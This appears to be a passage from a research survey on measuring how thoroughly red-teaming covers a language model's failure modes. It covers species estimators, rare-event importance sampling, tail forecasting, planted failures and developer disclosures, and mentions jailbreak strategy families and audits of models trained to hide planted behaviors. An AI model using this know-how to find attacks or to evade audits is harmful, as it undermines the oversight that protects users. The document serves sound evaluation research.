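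A fuzzer can run a million inputs in minutes, while a red team may have only a few thousand successful attacks. Red teams are therefore probably still in the early phase where these estimates are worst.

Red teams could at least collect the counts that Chao1 needs. A total, such as the 96 distinct vulnerabilities that ASPIRE found, isn't enough. Readers would also need to know how many of the 96 turned up once and how many twice. Song and colleagues' rarefaction curves come from the same branch of ecology but don't estimate how many failure modes remain undiscovered.

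### Attackers that learn from their successes

Most fuzzers save inputs that reach new code and build on them, so their chances of finding particular paths change during the test. Böhme calls the resulting error adaptive bias. In the JPEG test, the number of paths found seemed to be leveling off at around 3,000 after almost six hours. Then the fuzzer suddenly found many more, and the estimated coverage dropped steeply. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the standard estimators substantially underestimate the remaining risk in such tests, and proposed two new classes of estimators to deal with this.

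Attackers trained by reinforcement learning have the same problem, as do most search-based ones. If an attacker follows up every discovery with variants, it soon finds each mode many times, so f1, the number of modes found exactly once, stays near zero however many modes remain undiscovered.

One way around this is to stop training the attacker and draw new, independent attacks from it, though the estimate then applies only to that version of the attacker. Another is to count runs or people instead of attacks, so that a failure mode counts once for each run or person that found it, regardless of how many times they did.

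Counting by participant instead of by attack can more than double the estimate, as Dziemian and colleagues' five reusable attack templates show. Every template appears in at least three attacks, so counting by attack gives f1 = 0 and a Chao1 estimate of five templates in total. Four templates were used by one participant each and the fifth by nine, so counting by participant gives f1 = 4, f2 = 0 and an estimate of 5 + 4 · 3/2 = 11. Five templates are far too few for a reliable figure, but counting by participant makes more sense because one person's attacks are hardly independent of each other.

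Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, propose using this choice as a check. Fuzzing researchers often group inputs into 15-minute intervals and record what each group covered. Switching to 60-minute intervals shouldn't change the estimated total much, so a large change suggests that the estimator is unreliable. The paper is a plan for testing 12 estimators this way and has no results yet. A red team could run the same check by grouping its attacks by session, day or participant and comparing the estimates.

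A simpler proposal is to wait until f1 has fallen to f2, on the theory that the fuzzer has by then learned most of what it can from its discoveries. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) plan to test this by checking whether fuzzers with and without feedback give matching estimates at that point, in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*. If all species are equally likely, f1 is provably at least as large as the number of missing species from then on. Without that assumption, the rule can fail. In the six-strategy example, once A to E have each appeared three times, f1 and f2 are both zero, even if F is still missing.

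A tester may be able to decide when to stop without estimating the total number of failure modes. In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Lee and colleagues consider stopping when new discoveries fall below a set rate, such as ten new branches of code per 15 minutes, and try to predict when that will happen. For a red team, the equivalent rate would be new failure modes per thousand attacks.

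### The effect of grouping

All these estimates depend on what counts as one mode. For 1,000 different successful attacks, f1 is 1,000 and the missing mass is 100% if every distinct text is its own mode, but the missing mass is zero if all jailbreaks count as one mode. Both figures are correct, because the next success will be a jailbreak and will almost certainly have new wording.

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, show the effect on data from wearable motion sensors. They define blind-spot mass as the total probability of all states with fewer than τ examples in the data:

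B(τ) = Σ p_i · [1 if state i has fewer than τ examples, otherwise 0].

With τ = 1, the blind-spot mass is the missing mass. The researchers first grouped the data by activity, which gave 14 states. Adding the sensor's tilt gave 44 states, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. The blind-spot mass rose with each refinement, although the data stayed the same. With a still finer grouping, about 95% of the probability lay in states with fewer than five examples. The figure was similar for 275 hospital admissions grouped by diagnosis.

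Although the paper presents this as a Good–Turing method, it calculates these figures from each state's observed share. An unseen state has an observed share of zero, so the 95% covers only states with one to four examples.

The idea could still be useful to a developer who wants to train on several examples of each mode. The Good–Turing estimate of the total probability of modes found exactly once is 2 · f2/n, which is also 1.2% in the example. So B(2), the probability that the next success belongs to a mode with fewer than two examples, is about 2.4%.

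Labeling errors affect these estimates more than most diversity scores, because the estimates depend heavily on a few rare modes. Suppose 6 of the 12 modes found once are mislabeled examples of common modes. Then the tester has found 34 modes, f1 is 6, the missing mass is 0.6%, and Chao1 gives 37 modes instead of 52. Even experts make such errors. Böhme cites a study in which specialists judged whether two pictures showed the same species of bumblebee and were right only 60% of the time. A red team can check for these errors by having several people read the 12 attacks that revealed the modes found once, even if it can't have them read all 1,000.

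Errors in the other direction are harder to notice. If a labeler files new strategies under old names, f1 will fall to zero once every listed strategy has appeared twice. In a capture–recapture estimate, if the labeler gives the same mode different names for two attackers, their overlap shrinks. If that happened to 3 of the 18 modes X and Y share, the estimated total would rise from 40 to 48.

Some attacks also count toward several modes at once. Successes in the Gray Swan data often have several strategy labels, so one unusual attack could add three or four to f1. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an extreme example from fuzzing, where a program's first run touches 23 new pieces of code. The formula f1/n then gives 23, which can't be a probability. They instead count the inputs that contain at least one species found once, and divide that number by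 n. If the 12 rare labels in the example all came from 4 attacks, the estimated missing mass would be 0.4% instead of 1.2%. On eight real programs, the corrected estimate's median error was one-fifth of Good–Turing's.

The formulas also need a complete log of successful attacks, including repeats. Rainbow Teaming's archive keeps at most one attack per cell, so each filled cell would look like a mode found once. For 80 filled cells, Chao1 would give 80 + 80 · 79/2 = 3,240 modes, although the grid has only 100 cells. Removing near-duplicates from a dataset before publishing it inflates the estimate in the same way, but less severely.

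### When the target changes during testing

*Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) distinguishes random outcomes with fixed probabilities, which the estimators can handle, from outcomes that depend on something earlier tests have changed. Ordinary sampling from a language model falls in the first group, while an agent that remembers previous conversations or a service that starts blocking a tester's account falls in the second. For software, the paper recommends restoring exactly the same state before each test, which also works for an agent if the tester can reset its memory and files.

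Repairs during testing distort the estimates more. Suppose a developer fixes each failure mode as soon as it appears, so it cannot appear again. After 40 successes, the tester has found 40 modes once each. The estimated missing mass is 100%, and Chao1 gives 40 + 40 · 39/2 = 820 modes, even if the target originally had only 41.

Retraining a target, as Active Attacks does between rounds, has less predictable effects. It may remove some modes, make others rarer, and introduce new ones, so an estimate that pools successes from all rounds wouldn't apply to any single version of the target. Rerunning the old attacks on the final version shows which known modes survive, but it can't replace a new sample, because the attacker developed those attacks against earlier versions. To estimate how many modes remain undiscovered in the final version, the tester has to freeze it and collect new successes.

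## How can rare failures be estimated and coverage claims checked?

The species estimators rely on counts of successful attacks, so a tester who has found none can't use them but can still put an upper limit on how often the target fails. A tester with a very effective attacker has a different problem, because the attacker's success rate doesn't show how often ordinary users would cause the same failures.

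### What a clean test shows

If a target fails on a share p of inputs, the chance that n independent inputs all pass is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces the discussion to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who stressed that seeing no events doesn't show there is no risk.

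Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how often a target would pass a test by luck:

| True failure rate | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 10,000 trials | 100,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | practically 0 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | practically 0 |
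| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

AdvBench has 520 requests, and the largest of the eight test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100. Either is large enough to rule out a failure rate of 1%, but a target that fails once in 10,000 inputs would usually pass both.

The bound applies only to the distribution the inputs came from. Suppose the developer in the six-strategy example has fixed A to E but doesn't know about F. Human attackers now succeed in 0.009% of attempts, so 3,000 human attempts have a 76% chance of producing no failure. If none occurs, the resulting bound of 0.1% is correct for those attackers, but an adversary who uses only F succeeds 90% of the time.

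Test sets can also differ a lot from ordinary use. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real chatbot queries. The average word similarity was 0.18 within the test sets and 0.057 between them and the real queries. But the test sets were meant to represent real attacks, and this comparison doesn't show how close they are to those.

The trials must also be independent. If a tester writes 3,000 attacks from 120 templates, 25 from each, the outcomes within a template will probably be alike. A standard correction divides the number of trials by

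1 + (m − 1) · ρ,

where m is the number of attacks per template and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With ρ = 0.1, the 3,000 attacks are worth about 880 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.1% to roughly 0.34%. Adaptive attackers need a stricter rule. If each attempt builds on the last, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, however many attempts it contains. A hundred failed revisions of one attack are therefore much weaker evidence than a hundred fresh starts.

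### Using an attacker as the sampler

If users trigger a certain failure once in a million inputs, a tester would need about 100 million user inputs to see it 100 times. An attacker that triggers it once in a hundred attempts would need only 10,000 attempts, but its 1% success rate isn't the users' rate. Importance sampling estimates the users' rate from the attacker's successes by weighting each one according to how much less often users would write that input than the attacker would.

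Write p(x) for the probability that a user writes the input x, q(x) for the probability that the attacker writes it, and J(x) for the judge's verdict, 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The users' failure rate is

μ = Σ p(x) · J(x) = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · J(x).

The second form is an average over the attacker's inputs, so the tester can draw N attacks and calculate

μ̂ = (1/N) · Σ_i [p(x_i)/q(x_i)] · J(x_i).

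In the example, suppose the attacker is 10,000 times as likely as users to produce each failing input. Each success then has a weight of 0.0001. If 100 of 10,000 attacks succeed, the estimate is 100 · 0.0001 / 10,000, or one in a million, with a standard error of about 10% of the estimate.

Now suppose the failure has two equally common forms and the attacker can produce only one of them, still once in a hundred attempts. Each success then has a weight of 0.00005, and the estimate is one in two million, half the true rate. The tester would again see about 100 successes with equal weights and calculate a 10% error, and couldn't tell from the data that the estimate misses half the failures.

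If an attacker produces the second form only once in a billion attacks, the estimate is correct on average, but nearly every run of 10,000 attacks will miss that form and return half the true rate. About one run in 100,000 will include it. That single success has a weight of 500, which raises the estimate to about 5%, or 50,000 times the true rate.

The tester can prevent such large overestimates by drawing some inputs from the user distribution. If a tenth come from that distribution, no weight can exceed 10. But those 1,000 inputs would almost certainly not contain the second form either, so the estimate would usually still be half the true rate.

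Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage. They warn that a tester can't use the observed weights to confirm that the sampler covers failures it hasn't produced. They also note that training a sampler to produce a rare event can concentrate it on the versions that are easiest to find, which makes the others harder to find. Mode collapse in an attacker has the same effect. In the original six-strategy example, a tester whose attacker used only F would estimate the human failure rate at 0.009% instead of 18.7%.

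The ideal sampler makes every failing input more likely by the same factor. In theory, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty produces this sampler if the starting model writes as users do and each input either always or never causes a failure. But the attackers trained so far have produced a much narrower range of inputs.

The tester must also be able to calculate the weights. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) point out that any red-teaming method can become an importance sampler if the tester can compute the ratio p(x)/q(x). For an attacker model that writes each attack in one go, q(x) is the product of its token probabilities. For a search that revises an attack dozens of times, q(x) is much harder to calculate. Nobody knows p(x) exactly, so the tester needs a model of the users, and the estimate holds only for that model. An imitation-trained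 attacker could serve as the model of the users even if it rarely finds a failure itself.

### Attempts to measure very rare failures

Wu and Hilton tested estimation methods on a small version of the problem, where they could check the answers. They gave tiny language models, with one, two or four layers, random inputs from eight simple distributions. For each model and distribution, the task was to estimate how often each of 256 tokens would be the model's top choice for the next word. They found the true rates by running about 4.3 billion random inputs, and these rates lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs of the model.

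Two of the methods used importance sampling, and one of these adapted the gradient search GCG to take a random walk through possible inputs. Two others recorded the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, fitted a distribution to it and extrapolated to the rare event, without searching for a failing input. Importance sampling did best, and both approaches beat random sampling.

Extrapolation could still be useful for failures that no attacker can find. For example, Wu and Hilton describe a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function. Finding an input that produces a chosen output is practically impossible, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate because the function's outputs behave as if they were random.

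In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) reused the same models and inputs. For the rarest tokens, the importance samplers often found no input that produced the token, and so gave an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had handled such zeros by adjusting each method's estimates using the true rates, which a developer testing a real system wouldn't have. The better extrapolation method avoided zeros but overestimated the rarest events. Parulekar and Liu's own method, which breaks a rare event into a series of more likely steps in the model's internal activity, was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token. Overestimating can be the safer mistake, and the extrapolation method scored better when Parulekar and Liu penalized underestimates heavily.

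Other recent work keeps the prompt fixed and estimates how often the target's random sampling leads to a failure. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, 1.6% of the requests led to a harmful response. When the researchers sampled 10,000 responses per request, 74.0% of the requests led to at least one harmful response.

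Sampling that much takes a lot of compute, so they altered each model's internal activity to make it less safe, sampled from the altered version, and weighted the results to correct for the change. This matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They then used the method to test harmless-looking rewordings of requests. One request to the model Phi-4 had an estimated failure probability of 5 in a trillion, but the worst of its 25 paraphrases had an estimated probability of 0.15%. A very low estimate for one prompt is therefore weak evidence that the model will rarely fail on similar prompts.

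Yang and colleagues estimated even rarer events by training a copy of the model to produce them. They tested the method on GPT-2 and the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma 2, using more than 300 events, some with probabilities as low as one in a billion. In the setting where results were easiest to verify, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for the rarest events, with training included. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model, with no separate sampler, and keep shifting their sampling toward partial responses that seem to be heading for a failure.

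These methods could complement an attacker model, which finds prompts worth examining but gives only a rough idea of how often each one works. The methods don't find prompts, and most need access to the target's weights or internal activity.

### Forecasting the worst of many inputs

A developer may have tested a thousand prompts and want to know about the worst of the next 100,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, proposed a way to forecast this even when no test prompt has caused a failure. They start with each prompt's elicitation probability P, the chance that one sampled response shows the unwanted behavior, and convert it to a score:

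ψ = −ln(−ln P).

Extreme-value theory, which describes the largest values in random samples, suggests that the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ should be roughly a straight line for high scores:

ln S(ψ) ≈ a · ψ + b.

The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores. Setting S(ψ) to 1/n gives the score that one prompt in n should exceed:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a.

Suppose the line implies that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−6 and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and because the line is straight, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in prompts. One prompt in 10,000 should then reach about 10^−2.7, and one in 100,000 about 10^−1.8, or 1.7%.

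To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most of these tests, P was the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but is much narrower than the probability of any harmful answer. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

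In a smaller test, the researchers estimated P by sampling full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checking them for a keyword. The forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt's P would exceed 50% in three cases out of four.

The forecasts can also help a tester choose an attacker. Jones and colleagues compared two attackers, one of which cost 10 to 100 times as much per prompt as the other, and predicted which would find the more dangerous prompt on the same budget. Their predictions were right in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the attackers' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the predictions were right 79% of the time.

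All of these tests drew the small and the large set from the same source. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic, with P as the chance that the response would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, the forecast was about 60 times too low.

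They trace such errors to chance, to curvature in what should be a straight line, and to rare kinds of input that the test set lacks. The last is the coverage problem again. If one prompt in 100 million causes a failure, a test of a million prompts will probably contain no such prompt, while ten billion prompts in real use will contain about a hundred. If the common prompts carry no information about the rare kind, no forecasting method can make up for that. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore fine-tune the target so that its highest scores follow the line more closely. In a game where a model had to protect a password, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60.

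### Planting known failures

A tester can also check an attacker directly by planting failures in a target and seeing how many the attacker finds. If it finds 15 of 20 planted failures, its estimated detection rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 51% to 91%. If it also finds 30 natural failure modes, the simplest estimate of the total number of natural modes is 30 / 0.75 = 40.

Planting failures is a form of capture–recapture, and it fails for the same reason if the planted failures are easier or harder to find than the natural ones. Testers can plant only failures they have thought of. If all 20 planted failures respond to role-play and false authority, an imitation-trained attacker will do well, but the result won't show whether it can find strategies like F.

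Alignment auditing, in which investigators look for hidden behaviors in a model, uses planted behaviors in a similar way. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with planted behaviors, trained them not to confess, and had an AI agent investigate them with different sets of tools. The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behavior. Models that had learned it from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that had learned it from demonstrations, and stronger training against confessing also made auditing harder. Some tools that worked well by themselves didn't help the agent.

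A single detection rate could therefore badly mislead readers about failures that arose in ordinary training. It would be safer to plant each weakness in several ways and report a separate rate for each. Auditing results also don't carry over directly to attacker models, because an auditor has to work out what is unusual about a model, while an attacker has to write an input that makes it fail.

Testers can also use planted failures to measure how strongly an unsuccessful attack campaign suggests that a model is safe. Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe targets and 10% of acceptable ones. One unsuccessful campaign then divides the odds that the target is unsafe by nine. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable targets, an unsuccessful one divides the odds by only 1.5. Kaur therefore argues that a high attack success rate is a poor measure of how informative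 an attacker is. To learn the success rate against unsafe targets, a tester needs reference models known to have the weakness. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their testing succeeds against them.

### Withholding a family of attacks

Another check is to hide an entire family of attacks from the attacker and see whether the attacker rediscovers that family. Hiding a random sample of attacks would make the test much too easy, because close variants would remain in the training data. The tester has to remove the family from the training record, the prompt examples and any list of strategies the attacker sees. The attacker then gets a fixed number of attempts, and the tester counts how many succeed using the hidden family. It helps to run a second attacker trained on the full record, because if that one also fails, the target may be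 resistant to the family.

Researchers already test defenses this way. In *AttentionSwitch* (2026), a defense trained only on plain harmful requests rejected an average of 96.44% of attacks, compared with 96.58% when it was also trained on jailbreaks. In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026), a detector for attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions caught 99.98% of attacks from families left out of its training, with no false alarms.

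These figures aren't evidence that attackers would do as well. An attacker has to invent the unfamiliar part of a new attack, while a defense can recognize the attack by something it shares with familiar ones, such as the harmful request inside it.

Tests of attackers more often withhold tasks or target models from training than attack strategies. Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-Red on new tasks and replayed attacks from its training against GPT versions it hadn't trained on. The results show that the attacks carry over to other tasks and targets, but GPT-Red could have used familiar strategies throughout. PIPETTE's test on unseen attacks came closer to testing for new strategies, though it didn't require the attacker to produce them.

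Wallace and colleagues also found that they could easily steer GPT-Red with a few examples or general advice about strategy. This would help explain a failed test. If the attacker succeeds once someone names the missing strategy, it was already able to use that strategy but hadn't tried it unprompted.

The main weakness of withholding is that a tester can rarely remove a published attack from the attacker's pretraining data. An attacker that "rediscovers" role-play was probably trained on many descriptions of it.

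### Looking back at later attacks

Attacks that nobody had published when the attacker was trained avoid much of this problem. In a look-back test, the tester freezes the attacker, its log of successes, the target and the rule for grouping attacks into failure modes. Months later, the tester collects strategies that other people have discovered since, keeps those that work on the frozen target, and checks how many were already in the log. If 12 of 20 were, the attacker had already found 60% of them, with a 95% confidence interval from about 36% to 81%.

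The frozen target matters because a newer version may have weaknesses that the old one lacked. The people who match later attacks to the log should also not know which matches would favor the attacker, since a lenient judge could count almost anything as "fictional framing". Even then, the test can reveal only missed failures that someone has found and disclosed, so an attacker that found all of those may still have missed others.

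Older records of human attacks give a rough idea of what such a test might find. Role-play was missing from the crowdworkers' 2022 attacks but was the most popular strategy among the students in Rome. The two groups attacked different models, so this isn't a proper look-back test, but it shows how quickly a record can become outdated.

Rerunning old human attacks on a newly trained target, as Wallace and colleagues did with GPT-5.6, shows whether the target now resists those attacks, but not whether the attacker had anticipated them.

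### What developers report

Outsiders can apply few of these checks to developers' published results. In Kaur's preliminary review of nine public safety disclosures for leading models, only one result came with exact counts of both failures and trials, and no disclosure reported how strongly the trials depended on each other.

Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reports that 4 of 328 test prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. This gives a failure rate of 1.2% per prompt, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. Readers therefore can't calculate the failure rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

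Budgets can be just as hard to interpret. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes human red teaming of a system that screens a model's conversations for dangerous content. Participants looked for one technique that would work on eight harmful questions. An answer counted if it earned at least half the score of an unprotected model's answer, and a technique counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five questions. The organizers' query total included only users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, since others might have been using the free access for something else. That rule is sensible, but it makes the total depend on how often the system under test refused queries. The total also doesn't measure how many different techniques people tried.

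Kaur proposes a standard form for reporting a test that found no failures. The form includes the attack method, the number of independent trials, the success rate against a target known to be unsafe, and the success rate of attacks from withheld families. Developers already have most of this information when they run a test. The form omits the number of failure modes found and the rule for grouping them, so readers could not estimate mode coverage even from a completed form.
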